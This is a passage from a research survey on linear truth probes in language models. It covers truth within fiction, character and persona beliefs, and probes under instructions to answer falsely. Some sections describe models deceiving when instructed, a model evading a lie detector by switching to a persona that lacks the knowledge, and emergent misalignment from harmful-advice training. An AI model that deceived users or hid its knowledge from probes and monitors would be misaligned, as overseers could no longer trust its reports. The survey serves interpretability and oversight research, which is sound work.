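Some stories also contradict themselves. Watson's one war wound is in his shoulder in some Holmes stories and in his leg in others. Lewis divides such a fiction into consistent fragments and considers two rules. Under the first, a statement is true in the whole fiction if it is true in every fragment. Under the second, it is true if it is true in at least one. He came to prefer the second rule, which makes it true that Watson's wound is in his shoulder and also true that it is in his leg. That may be right about Holmes,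 but it would label the same sentence both true and false. The first rule suits a dataset better because it leaves the disputed sentences unlabeled.

#### Whose facts carry over

Analysis 1 implies that the Earth orbits the Sun in a medieval tale that never mentions astronomy, because it does so in the worlds nearest to ours, although the tale's author and audience believed the opposite. To avoid this, Lewis's Analysis 2 measures distance from worlds in which the shared beliefs of the story's original community are true, so the Sun orbits the Earth in the tale. Badura and Berto repeat the objection that if a novelist in Nazi Germany who opposed the regime wrote about a Jewish hero, Analysis 2 would make the regime's view of Jews true in the novel.

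The two versions give the same results for capitals, because almost everyone's beliefs about them are correct. They give different results for popular misconceptions, so a designer should avoid those unless the story states whether they are true in it.

Apart from such misconceptions, a fact that the story neither mentions nor affects has the same truth value in the story as in reality, so all sentences about it are aligned items. Opposed items have to come from the story's departures from reality or their consequences. Consequences are especially useful because they need not repeat the story's words. For example, "Italian senators work in Paris" is true in the Paris story on any natural reading, although the story never mentions senators.

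Under Lewis's rule, a designer could also leave the unchanged capitals out of the story, but stating them keeps the two halves of the dataset matched.

### FLEED and fictional truth

FLEED, a dataset by Ying and colleagues, has the largest set of fictional truths in the probing literature. Its name stands for its fictional, logical, empirical, ethical and definitional claims. The ethical part contains 4,000 short items from an existing dataset about whether actions are wrong. Each of the other four parts has about 1,200 claims, half of them true. For these four parts, Ying and colleagues asked Google's language model Gemini-3-Pro to write true claims, then to make each one false by adding "not", changing a quantity or substituting wrong information. "Peter Pan can fly" became "Peter Pan cannot fly", and Captain America's real name changed from Steve Rogers to Tony Stark. They removed poor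 items by hand.

Every fictional, logical, empirical and definitional claim appears as the assistant's reply to "Please tell me a fact," with no story before it. The probes use Llama 3.3 70B's activations at layer 33, averaged over the words of the claim. Within each kind of truth, the AUROC was above 0.95. The probes transferred well between fictional and empirical claims, but not to sets where the user expects a falsehood or pushes a mistaken answer. Part of the transfer between fictional and empirical claims may come from wording. Both use "not" to turn a true claim into a false one, so a probe that partly detects "not" would do better than chance on both.

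The directions of these probes were often nearly perpendicular even when transfer was almost perfect. A probe fitted on definitional claims scored 0.99 on empirical ones, although the ordinary cosine for most pairs was near zero. Activations vary mainly along fewer than 200 directions out of 8,192, and the remaining components of a probe's weights hardly affect its scores. Ying and colleagues therefore weight the comparison by the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

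$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}}.$$

A large angle between two truth directions, such as the angles that *How Context Shapes Truth* reports for prompts with and without a passage, doesn't by itself mean that a probe will fail to transfer. For example, if activations have two components and the second is always zero, the probes (1, 5) and (1, −5) give identical scores, even though their ordinary cosine is −0.92. Their weighted cosine is 1. Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in transfer AUROC, compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine.

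Ying and colleagues also removed from the activations everything a linear probe could use to detect one kind of truth, and then refitted the probes. Detection of that kind fell to chance, while probes for the other kinds still worked on their own data. So the model's representations of fictional and empirical truth overlap only partly. The difference might reflect a distinction between truth in a novel and truth in reality, but it might equally reflect subject matter, since claims about Frodo and claims about planets share little vocabulary.

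### Why the Frodo pair is not a crossed test

"Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true in the novel, and a variant that names the wrong place is not. We can read these sentences in two ways, and whether we can learn anything from the pair about truth in the world depends on which reading we use.

On a literal reading both sentences are false in reality, because Frodo never existed. World truth $W$ is −1 for both, and the score formula $s = aW + bC + gWC + \varepsilon$ becomes

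$$s = -a + (b-g)\,C + \varepsilon.$$

The weight on world truth, $a$, lowers both scores equally, so it cancels in the comparison. The pair measures how strongly the probe responds to truth in the novel among statements that are false in the world. It can't show which property affects the score more when the two conflict.

The other reading takes the sentence as a report about the book. García-Carpintero distinguishes a sentence that an author writes within a novel from the same sentence used by a reader to describe the plot. Lewis takes the reader's version to have an unstated prefix, "in the fiction". "In *The Lord of the Rings*, Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is a true statement about a real book. "Please tell me a fact" invites this reading. The pair is then an ordinary aligned pair, with one statement true in both senses and the other false in both, and its score gap depends only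 on $a+b$.

A crossed test needs a fiction that makes claims about real things and gets some of them wrong. In Philip Roth's novel *The Plot Against America*, Charles Lindbergh defeats Franklin Roosevelt in the presidential election of 1940. This gives four sentences in which two names trade places:

| Sentence | In reality | In the novel |
|---|---|---|
| Roosevelt won the presidential election of 1936 | true | true |
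| Lindbergh won the presidential election of 1936 | false | false |
| Roosevelt won the presidential election of 1940 | true | false |
| Lindbergh won the presidential election of 1940 | false | true |

The prompt should contain a passage that tells the story, and the test sentence should continue that passage. Putting "In Roth's novel" in front of each sentence would undo the crossing, because "In Roth's novel, Lindbergh won the presidential election of 1940" is true in reality. The same kind of test can use a retelling of a novel. If the prompt contains a version of Tolkien's story in which Boromir takes the Ring to Mordor, then "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true in Tolkien's book and false in the retelling. A probe's score on that sentence would show whether the probe follows the passage or the book as the model remembers it.

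No published dataset appears to cover all four combinations of truth in a story and truth in reality, though some come close. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) includes statements about fictional cities, drugs and diseases, but labels them neither true nor false. To test whether models answered consistently, Khatun and Brown (2024), in *Assessing Language Models' Worldview for Fiction Generation*, asked nine models both "Is this true?" and "Is this true in the real world?" about 885 statements. Only Zephyr-7B and GPT-4 Turbo were largely consistent. The study did not label the statements by their truth in any story, and it examined the models' answers but not their activations.

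Khatun and Brown's second experiment shows that a model may not write the story it was asked for. They asked four models for short stories in which a given statement is true. In stories about unicorns, the creatures typically did not exist until someone found one in the jungle, so the statement was false in the opening and true at the end. In some stories by Mistral-7B-OpenOrca, the statement was never more than one character's belief. A designer who assumed that the models had followed the request would have mislabelled these stories. The models date from 2023, and newer ones may follow the request better, but checking the stories takes little work.

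### A factuality direction in Gemma 3

Lampinen and colleagues, whose opposite-day result came up earlier, come closest to testing what a probe does when a conversation departs from reality. They worked mainly with the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3. They used yes/no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", and "Yes" was the factual answer to half of them. They placed each answer in the model's turn and read the activation at the word "Yes" or "No", so they could score both the factual and the non-factual answer to every question, whichever one the model would have chosen.

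The probe was a logistic regression, fitted on 90% of the generic questions. To summarise its output, Lampinen and colleagues define a margin. If $\phi(q, a)$ is the probe's raw score for answer $a$ to question $q$, and $a^+$ and $a^-$ are the factual and the non-factual answer, then

$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big].$$

Suppose a probe scores the factual and non-factual answers to one question 3 and −2, and those to another question −1 and 1.5. The margin is 5 − 2.5 = 2.5, which is positive even though the probe scores the non-factual answer higher on the second question. When the conversation supports the non-factual answers, the questions are opposed items, so a negative margin means that the probe gives higher scores overall to the answers the conversation supports.

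#### Opposite day and the refit

The opposite-day prompt has three exchanges. In the first, the user announces the game and the model's scripted reply is that today is not opposite day and that it will not give opposite answers, so the reply already follows the rule of the game. The other two are example exchanges with scripted answers, one of which places the Fortune 500 companies in Antarctica. The probe's separation between factual and non-factual answers shrank after the announcement and reversed during the examples. A direction fitted on questions about ethics also reversed, as did both directions in another model, Qwen3 14B.

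This prompt changes what an answer means, because under the rules of the game "Yes" stands for "No". It doesn't describe a world where the Earth is larger than the Sun. A probe that follows the intended meaning of an answer should reverse here, even if it tracks world truth perfectly. Lampinen and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the direction reflects which behaviour the model treats as correct. Post-training makes factual answers the correct behaviour in ordinary chat, so data from ordinary chat can't separate correct behaviour from factual truth.

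Lampinen and colleagues removed this aliasing by refitting the probe on the generic questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, labelled by world truth in both cases. The training set therefore crossed world truth with the answer the game called for. They used the refitted probe for the rest of their main experiments.

#### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

Lampinen and colleagues then tested the refitted probe on two long conversations that other models had produced. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. They replayed each conversation as though Gemma had taken part in it. After each exchange, they scored a set of generic questions and a set on the conversation's topic, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective conscious experiences).

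The probe continued to rank the generic answers correctly, but its ranking of the on-topic answers reversed, so the margin for them became negative in both conversations. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way. The table shows how often they were factual:

| Questions | No earlier text | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
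| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | not tested |
| Chakras | 77.8% | not tested | not tested | 0% |

After the chakras conversation, a monitor learns little from the probe that it couldn't learn from the model's answers, since both have moved away from the facts. Results on identity questions also got worse there, which makes sense if the model has just called itself a god.

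The stability of the generic questions calls for some caution because Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer on held-out generic questions, using prompts that included the test conversations themselves. They wanted the most robust direction available, so their method favoured layers where the generic questions held up. However, their plots of every layer show the same ordering of conditions wherever factuality was readable at all, from about layer 24 onwards. The original probe, trained without the opposite-day data, also gave similar results on both conversations. Crossing the training data with one cue made the probe robust to that cue but did little to make it robust to the conversations.

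Several variations support the main result. When Lampinen and colleagues held the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, the on-topic answers reversed as they had in the replay. The effect was somewhat weaker in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma and almost absent in a 4-billion-parameter one. Contrast-Consistent Search, a method that finds a direction without labels, also tended to fall below chance on the on-topic questions, and after a conversation it often failed on the generic ones too.

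#### A story marked as science fiction

In a further experiment, the model's scripted reply contains a story the user asked for. After a story about a civilisation inside the Sun, the probe's scores for questions on the topic barely changed. The scores changed somewhat more after a story about a language model with the tested model's name that becomes conscious, but still much less than after the conversations. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that models adapt more to a role they appear to have played than to an open pretence.

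This is weaker evidence about truth in stories than it may seem, because the user asks the questions after the story has ended, in an ordinary chat turn. A question about life inside the Sun is most naturally about the real Sun. The correct answer in context is then the same as the correct answer in the world, so the scores of a probe that tracked truth in context perfectly should not change. Testing whether the direction follows a story would require scoring sentences that continue the story and comparing them with the same sentences after it has ended. A conversation about chakras has no such boundary, because the model made the claims in its own voice in earlier turns and the next question is part of the same exchange.

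### Has the model's assessment changed?

The reversal may occur because the direction tracks truth in context, and the conversation changed the context but not the model's own assessment of chakras. Alternatively, the conversation may have changed that assessment, and the probe is detecting the change correctly.

Lampinen and colleagues favour a version of the former, in which the activations adapt to the role the model is playing. Their best evidence is a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it. The probe's ranking swung back and forth as the speaker changed, which fits a change of role, since a settled assessment is unlikely to reverse with every turn. Similarly, adding one exchange in which the user calls the chakras conversation an evaluation and the model criticises its own answers moved the scores much of the way back, though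 the margin stayed below zero.

*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) suggests that a false claim in the prompt does not always replace what the model learned in training. Sutradhar and Roger put false facts in a labelled section of the system prompt of Qwen3-8B. They then decoded its middle-layer activations with a Jacobian lens, a fitted linear map that estimates which words an activation makes the model more likely to produce, and counted words such as "false" and "incorrect". In the unmodified model, these words appeared much more often than with an empty prompt. The model also rarely treated the false facts as its own knowledge (9% of the time on simple questions), and when it went along with one, it almost always named the prompt as the source.

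Sutradhar and Roger changed this by fine-tuning the model on documents about up to 10,000 false facts, each document preceded by its fact in the prompt. On facts the model had never seen, the rate rose to 86%, and the words for falsity fell to the level they had for true facts. So a prompt can remove the internal sign of falsity in a model trained to accept such prompts, but it did not do so in the ordinary model. The lens readings for the ordinary model used text written by the fine-tuned model, which might have affected them for reasons other than falsity, but readings from the prompt alone gave similar results. A bare assertion is a much weaker influence than a long conversation in which the model's own turns defend the claim, so the finding makes it more plausible that Gemma's assessment stays intact, but does not establish it.

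One of Lampinen and colleagues' results fits neither explanation well. They fitted another direction just before the answer, where it predicted "Yes", and added it to the activations. With no earlier text, this pushed Gemma towards "Yes" on the chakras questions, but after the chakras conversation it pushed Gemma towards "No". If the direction had kept its meaning while the statements moved along it, the push should have gone the same way both times. The push did go the same way in the consciousness conversation, and the result may not carry over to the factuality probe, which is a different direction. But it leaves open a third possibility, that a conversation can change what a direction does in the model.

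Researchers measure the model's default belief without the conversation, so that measurement can't show whether the activations still carry the belief during the conversation. Lampinen and colleagues' refit doesn't test this either, since its training questions were all generic. A better probe would be trained on on-topic questions from many conversations, labeled by truth in the world, with the model's earlier turns asserting falsehoods in some conversations and truths in others. It would then be tested on a conversation about a new topic. This is reasonable to try because Ying and colleagues found that fitting on all their datasets together recovered a direction that worked on each of them, even where probes fitted on one had failed on another. If the new probe ranked the chakras answers correctly while Gemma was calling itself a god, the activations would still carry the model's original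 assessment.

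## What a character or persona believes

In the chakras conversation Gemma had taken on a role, and a role can come with beliefs of its own. So can a character in a story, who may be wrong about facts that the story itself establishes. When a probe departs from world truth, it may be following the story as a whole or one person in it. To tell these apart, a dataset needs a third property, the character's belief. This story provides it:

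> Italy's capital had been Paris for thirty years. The Spanish ambassador, who never left his house, believed it was Milan, and every spring he sent his compliments there by way of Rome and Naples.

In reality the capital is Rome, in the story it is Paris, and in the ambassador's mind it is Milan. Naples is wrong on every count. We can extend the earlier score formula with a term $cB$, where $B$ is +1 if the ambassador would agree with the sentence and −1 if he wouldn't. Leaving out the products of the properties, the average scores are:

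| Sentence after the story | World, $W$ | Story, $C$ | Ambassador, $B$ | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome is the capital of Italy | +1 | −1 | −1 | $a-b-c$ |
| Paris is the capital of Italy | −1 | +1 | −1 | $-a+b-c$ |
| Milan is the capital of Italy | −1 | −1 | +1 | $-a-b+c$ |
| Naples is the capital of Italy | −1 | −1 | −1 | $-a-b-c$ |

Subtracting the Naples score from each of the others leaves $2a$, $2b$ and $2c$, so these four sentences give all three weights. The cities differ in fame, so a real dataset would repeat the design with other countries and swap the roles of Paris, Milan and Naples.

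A story about an ambassador who missed the change and still thinks the capital is Rome would be more natural, but his belief would match world truth on every sentence about the Italian capital, so those sentences could not separate the two.

### Noor and the milk pitcher

Psychologists use the false-belief task, a story about someone who has missed a change, to test whether a person understands that others can be mistaken. Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, took such stories from the BigToM benchmark and looked for the beliefs in a model's activations. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk. Noor sees the swap in only one of the story's two versions. A statement about the pitcher follows, with one label for what Noor believes and one for what an all-knowing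 observer, the "oracle", would say.

| Version | Statement | Oracle | Noor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains almond milk | true | true |
| Noor sees the swap | The pitcher contains oat milk | false | false |
| Noor doesn't see it | The pitcher contains almond milk | true | false |
| Noor doesn't see it | The pitcher contains oat milk | false | true |

This dataset crosses truth in the story with a character's belief. Truth in the world plays no part, because there is no real pitcher. The oracle's label marks only what is true in the story, though Zhu and colleagues treat it as the model's own belief.

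They fitted a separate logistic regression to every attention head in Mistral-7B-Instruct at the last token of the statement. These probes could decode the oracle's label from heads in all but the first layers, and did best in the middle layers. On Noor's belief, the probes for most heads did no better than guessing, but those for one group of heads in the middle layers exceeded 80% accuracy. A probe on some of these heads could also sort statements into all four rows of the table.

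Noor's label is harder for a linear probe to decode than the oracle's, because it is the product of the oracle's label and whether she saw the swap. A linear probe with access to only those two factors could reach at most 75% accuracy. Heads where the probe exceeds 80% therefore probably represent the product itself, though the margin is small and these are the best of about a thousand heads. The oracle's label is easier because almond milk is both the right answer and the last milk named in both versions of the story, so a probe could decode the label from a head that only tracks the most recent mention.

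*From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) extends the method to models that take video as input and reports that the protagonist's belief could be decoded from many of their attention heads.

To find out whether Mistral uses these directions, Zhu and colleagues added them to the activations of the best heads while the model answered questions about the stories. Adding random directions or the direction for Noor's belief alone changed almost nothing. Adding the direction for "true for Noor, false for the oracle" raised accuracy on false-belief questions from 33% to 66% and lowered it on true-belief questions from 95% to 85%. The share of stories for which Mistral answered both questions correctly rose from 31% to 58%.

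The same method gave a less convincing result on DeepSeek's 7B chat model. Accuracy rose from 47% to 74% on false-belief questions and fell from 73% to 63% on true-belief ones, but the share of cases with both correct rose only from 37% to 38%. An intervention that favoured whichever answer the oracle rejects would produce this pattern without making the model better at tracking what the character saw.

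### Blue for Anna, red in reality

In a later study, *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, Steele, Wen and Han (2026) gave models contexts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The prompt then continued with "Anna thinks the cup is", "In fact the cup is" or just "The cup is", and the model supplied a colour. The researchers shuffled the order of the clauses to control for which colour was mentioned last. As in Noor's story, "reality" means what the text says is real.

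The experiments used several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, along with Mistral-7B and OLMo-2-7B. In a related task, the three models with about 3 billion parameters failed, partly by repeating the last colour, while three 7B models succeeded whatever the order. The interventions therefore use models of 7B and above. Some of these models, which hadn't been tuned to follow instructions, needed a few worked examples before they answered the reality question reliably.

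The first intervention copies part of one prompt's activations into another. A search method finds a small set of directions along which copying the activation from a "red" prompt into a "blue" one changes the answer to red. Steele and colleagues ran the search on belief questions, then tested the directions on reality questions. The effect was 95% as large as on the belief questions in Qwen2.5-14B, 89% in Mistral and 87% in OLMo-2, compared with 3% for random directions. So the models seem to store the colour in the same place, a "value slot", whether it is the colour Anna believes or the real one.

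The second intervention acts on the last token of the question. The donor is a context about a different object in a different colour, and the search looks for directions that change whether the model gives the real colour or the believed one. For example, models usually complete "The cup is" with the real colour, red. Copying along these directions from a donor about someone's belief changed the answer to blue, the colour Anna believes the cup to be. This worked every time, and the model never gave the donor's colour. Steele and colleagues call these directions a router. A separate router changed the answer from the believed colour to the real one, and each router had at most 16% of its normal effect when used for the other's task.

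Removing a router from an ordinary run is a stricter test because it shows whether the model relies on those directions when nothing is copied in. In OLMo-2, removing the belief router cut accuracy on belief questions from 96% to 0%, and removing the reality router cut accuracy on reality questions from 100% to 2%. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

Although beliefs and facts share storage, a linear probe at the colour word in the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B could identify which kind of clause the word came from with 100% accuracy at layers 1 to 28. The copying experiments show only that the directions controlling the answer don't distinguish beliefs from facts.

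Steele and colleagues did not test truth probes, but their results may apply to the ambassador story. Bare questions got the real colour in 75% to 100% of cases, so a model given the bare sentence "Milan is the capital of Italy" would probably judge it by the story's facts. "The ambassador thinks Milan is the capital of Italy" would make his belief relevant. A designer who scores only bare sentences could therefore miss the ambassador's belief even if the model tracks it well.

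The designer can also leave the belief for the model to infer. In one set of prompts, Anna paints the cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees only one of them do it. Changing which painter Carol sees changed the colour that Qwen2.5-7B attributed to her in 99% of cases. Directions found on stated beliefs also worked on inferred ones, and vice versa, with 74% to 97% of their usual effect in the models without instruction tuning. Inferred beliefs are useful in a truth-probe dataset because the text doesn't have to contain the sentence "Carol believes the cup is blue", so a probe can't succeed by spotting repeated words.

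However, the prompts are short and similar, and the smaller Qwen models gave inconsistent results. Qwen2.5-7B passed the accuracy checks on only one of five samples of items, while the 14B model passed on all five. One control in the router experiment also failed on the Qwen models, and Steele and colleagues attribute the failure to donor prompts that differed slightly from the test prompts.

### Models trained to make Bob's mistakes

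Anna and Noor are people the text describes, whereas a persona is a character in whose voice the model answers, so its beliefs also determine the output. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* studied the simplest version of a persona, using the models introduced earlier that answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and wrongly when it mentions Bob. Mallen and colleagues trained 96 of these models, one for each pairing of 8 base models with 12 sets of questions.

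Bob answers by following incorrect rules, which sometimes give the correct answer. In arithmetic he adds one to the first digit of the correct result, and he places a city in the Northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

On Alice's prompts, the correct answer, Alice's opinion and the model's output are all the same. A probe fitted there could be reading any of them, and Bob's prompts separate the first from the other two. To measure how well a probe does on them, Mallen and colleagues compare its AUROC with a floor and a ceiling:

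$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{AUROC} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}{\text{AUROC}_{\text{ceiling}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The floor is the AUROC of a final-layer probe trained on Bob's prompts to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of one trained on Alice's prompts to predict the correct answers. Measured against the truth, they averaged 0.53 and 0.89. The best probe was a logistic regression on pairs of activations, one for each possible answer, trained only on Alice's prompts. On Bob's prompts it recovered 89% of the gap between floor and ceiling, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.53 + 0.89 × 0.36 = 0.85. When Mallen and colleagues trained it only on Alice's easiest questions and tested it on Bob's hardest, it recovered 75%.

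The hemisphere questions are the most informative, because the correct answer to "Does Bob think that [city] is in the Northern hemisphere?" depends on Bob's opinion. The probe still recovered 91% of the gap towards the facts. A probe that tracked either the named character's belief or the correct answer to the question would have matched Bob's opinion.

Because later layers sometimes follow the model's output, Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer whose AUROC on held-out Alice prompts exceeded 0.5 by at least 95% as much as the best layer's did. The rule needs no labels from Bob's prompts, but they proposed it after seeing that middle layers transferred better, so it is worth testing on other models, such as Jayabahu's.

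Mallen and colleagues had considered three ways in which a model might store what its personas know:

- Each persona's knowledge is readable only when that persona is present, in which case no probe could recover the truth from Bob's prompts.
- Every persona's knowledge is readable all the time.
- Only one central version, probably the truth or a typical person's view, is always readable, and the model adjusts its output to suit the persona.

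The transfer from Alice to Bob is evidence against the first explanation. Probes fitted to Bob's answers on Bob's prompts also did not switch to predicting the model's output on Alice's prompts, which favours the second explanation over the third. But these models had only two personas to learn, and Mallen and colleagues doubt that an ordinary model keeps every persona's knowledge active. They say it would be odd if what Jennifer Aniston knows could be read from the model in most contexts.

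Later researchers have tried to use personas rather than work around them. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the model to report what the model knows, in place of an external probe. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) hypothesises that behaviour carries over between situations through internal persona states, so a probe aimed at those states should transfer better than one fitted directly on a dataset's activations. It draws on a 2024 proposal by Joshi and colleagues that models learn clusters of truthful and untruthful personas from their training text. If that is right, a truth probe fitted on plain facts may partly detect whether the text sounds as if a reliable author wrote it.

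*The Geometry of Lies* (2026) warns that a model could deceive someone by switching to a persona that doesn't know the answer. The persona would say what it believes, so a probe for the persona's beliefs would not detect the deception.

### Playing Darwin

An experimenter who fine-tunes a Bob knows what Bob thinks. A role-played character is harder to label, and Sturgeon and colleagues give the example of Voldemort, whose views on most questions nobody knows. They chose historical personas instead, because an educated person in 1882 held many beliefs that are now known to be false. The main experiments use ten real figures, including Darwin and Marie Curie, and five types such as an Athenian chronicler. Claude wrote 120 statements of each kind for each persona. Four of the kinds cross truth today with the persona's belief, and for Darwin they include:

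| | Darwin would accept | Darwin would reject |
|---|---|---|
| False today | Era-believed: the luminiferous aether transmits light | Era-false: the Sun orbits the Earth |
| True today | Era-true: species evolve by natural selection | Era-disbelieved: the continents drift across the Earth |

The main comparison, along the top row, is between era-believed and era-false statements. Both kinds are false and cover matched topics, so a difference between their scores can't come from world truth.

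Sturgeon and colleagues brought out each persona in Llama 3.3 70B in four ways:

- A system prompt described the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge.
- Up to 32 questions and answers gave first-person biographical details without naming the character.
- Fine-tuning used 300 answers written in character.
- Open Character Training, a longer procedure, trained the model on a written account of the character's outlook and then on self-descriptions in the character's voice.

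The system prompt and the fine-tuning made the model claim the character's identity in almost every answer, while 32 biographical details made it do so in about half.

The truth probe was a logistic regression fitted on 1,600 of Marks and Tegmark's statements, with no persona present. Adopting a persona lowered the probe's scores for every kind of statement. At layer 30, the system prompt lowered scores by 1.88 for era-false statements and by 0.91 for era-believed ones. Sturgeon and colleagues call the difference, here 0.97, the protection gap. At layer 56, the gap was 0.86 for the system prompt, 0.46 for the biographical details, 0.93 for fine-tuning and 0.56 for Open Character Training. It was positive for all 15 personas under every method except Open Character Training, where it was positive for 14.

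The persona's belief affects the probe's scores, but the effect is small next to the gap between true and false statements. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, fine-tuning raised era-believed statements by only 0.05, to 0.43, compared with 0.86 for era-true statements. Sturgeon and colleagues conclude that role-play mostly changes what the model writes and leaves its representation of truth nearly intact.

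The bottom row of the table gave a different result from the top. Under the first three methods, era-disbelieved statements did not score significantly lower than era-true ones. If $b$ now stands for the weight on the persona's belief and $g$ for the weight on its product with world truth, the persona's belief shifts the score of false statements by $2(b-g)$ and of true ones by $2(b+g)$. The result would then make $g$ about equal to $-b$, so that Darwin's beliefs make falsehoods look less false but don't make modern truths look less true. However, the topics in the bottom row were not matched, which could hide an effect.

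The controls for the biographical details are also less clean than the main result implies. On Llama at layer 30, a character's own details gave a gap of 0.88, but details about other characters gave 0.67 and plain encyclopedia facts about 0.35. About three quarters of the effect appeared even when the details belonged to a different character. On Qwen3 8B, only the matching details gave a positive gap.

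#### Standing by the claim

Sturgeon and colleagues also tested whether the model would defend a persona's false belief. They put a claim in the model's turn, replied "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," and had another model judge the response. The fine-tuned personas defended 65% of era-true claims, 14% of era-believed ones and 0.5% of era-false ones. When challenged about the aether, the fine-tuned Darwin stayed in character but said he was no physicist and should not have spoken with such certainty. In a second test, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim.

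Statements with higher probe scores were defended more often. The defence rate was about 7% for statements one standard deviation below the average score and 27% for those one standard deviation above. The correlation was only 0.21, but it was positive for 14 of the 15 personas.

#### The contrast with harmful advice

The same tests showed much larger effects in models with emergent misalignment, a broad shift towards harmful behaviour that can follow training on a narrow set of bad examples, in this case bad medical advice. The probe comparison for these models uses false statements that deny historical atrocities or praise the people responsible.

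| Training of Llama 3.3 70B | Rise in probe score, from 0 (false) to 1 (true) | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on a persona | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 to 0.20 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The figures in the middle row are increases relative to era-false statements, at layers 30 and 56. Unlike the lighter methods, Open Character Training also lowered the scores of modern truths that people in the persona's era rejected.

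Training on harmful advice rotated the truth direction: on Llama, the cosine between the probes fitted before and after training was 0.58, compared with 0.97 for persona fine-tuning. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore fitted a new probe to each trained model, but the rises were as large or larger with the original probe. They suggest that persona training points the model to a character it already contains, while training on harmful advice changes its outlook more broadly.

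The comparison is uneven because claims about atrocities and claims about the aether differ in more than the training that preceded them. A control that matches the amount of training helps with one difference. With about 7,000 examples, the probe score on Llama rose by 0.44 after training on harmful advice and by 0.17 after training on Ada Lovelace's persona. With 4,000 examples on Qwen3 8B, both rises were close to zero. The defence rates are also hard to interpret, since the misaligned models defended false claims on every topic, including ordinary factual ones.

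#### What the probe may be tracking

Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their probe may track how coherent or likely a statement is. Whether any such score amounts to a belief is a further question. They fitted the probe on plain facts, whereas era-believed statements are plausible-sounding falsehoods. The probe also had trouble with chat formatting. On Llama, its AUROC on ordinary facts in chat format was 0.92 at layer 56 but at chance at layers 24 to 30. This weakens the layer 30 results, including the biographical controls.

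They fitted a second probe to separate era-believed from era-false statements. It was 95% accurate, and the cosine between its direction and the truth direction was −0.003. They take this to mean that the truth probe isn't just detecting what the persona would say. But Ying and colleagues found that probes with nearly perpendicular directions can still transfer almost perfectly, so a cosine near zero is weak evidence. The truth probe's average scores are stronger evidence, because they were nearly the same for both kinds of statement, −1.10 for era-believed and −0.97 for era-false.

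That comparison doesn't show what happens when the model is playing Darwin. A sentence about the aether is then more likely than one about the Sun orbiting the Earth, so the protection gap could be a difference in likelihood. One could check this by keeping only pairs of era-believed and era-false statements to which the model gives similar probabilities under the persona prompt, and seeing whether the gap remains.

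## What the model has been told or is expected to say

A prompt that asks a model to play Darwin gives it a character with beliefs and also tells it what kind of answer to write. An instruction such as "Answer this question wrongly" involves no character, but it still tells the model that the user wants a false answer.

An answer complies with a prompt if it does what the prompt asks. Companies train chat models to follow instructions and to be truthful, and most people ask questions because they want the right answer. In ordinary conversations the true answer is therefore almost always the compliant one. Expectation is a weaker form of the same cue, where nobody gives an instruction but the conversation makes clear which answer the user hopes for. Let $K$ be +1 if an answer is the one the prompt asks for or the user expects, and −1 if it isn't, and let $b$ now stand for the weight on $K$:

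$$s = aW + bK + \varepsilon.$$

As with truth in context, the ranking depends on $a+b$ when the true answer complies and on $a-b$ when the false one does. If both answers comply equally, it depends only on $a$. Researchers have built datasets of all three kinds.

### Honest and dishonest instructions

The simplest way to change what a model is supposed to say is to instruct it in the prompt. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked models to label statements "True" or "False" under three prompts: one telling the model to be honest and assess the statement correctly, one giving no such guidance, and one telling it to be deceptive and assess the statement incorrectly. On affirmative statements, Llama-3.1-8B was right 97% of the time under the honest prompt and 10% under the deceptive one. Mistral-7B mostly did not follow the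 deceptive prompt and was still right 92% of the time.

Long and colleagues then fitted linear probes at the last token before the answer to predict the label the model had been told to give. The probes worked well under all three prompts, and their accuracy peaked near layer 14 in Llama and layer 21 in Gemma-2-9B. Long and colleagues infer that the factual signal remains under the deceptive prompt and that later layers only swap the answer word.

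The experiment can't establish this because it used a separate probe for each prompt. Under the deceptive prompt, the instructed label is always the opposite of the truth, so reversing the sign of a probe for one gives an equally accurate probe for the other. Fitting a probe on the honest and deceptive prompts together, once with truth labels and once with instructed labels, would show whether the activations encode the truth, the instructed label or both.

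Many lie detectors have the same problem in their training data, because their developers contrast an honest instruction with a deceptive one and use the instruction as the label. Jayabahu works out how often this label is right. If a model lies at rate $d_h$ under the honest instruction and $d_d$ under the deceptive one, and both instructions are equally common, "the instruction was deceptive" agrees with "the model lied" on a fraction

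$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(1-d_h) + d_d\big]$$

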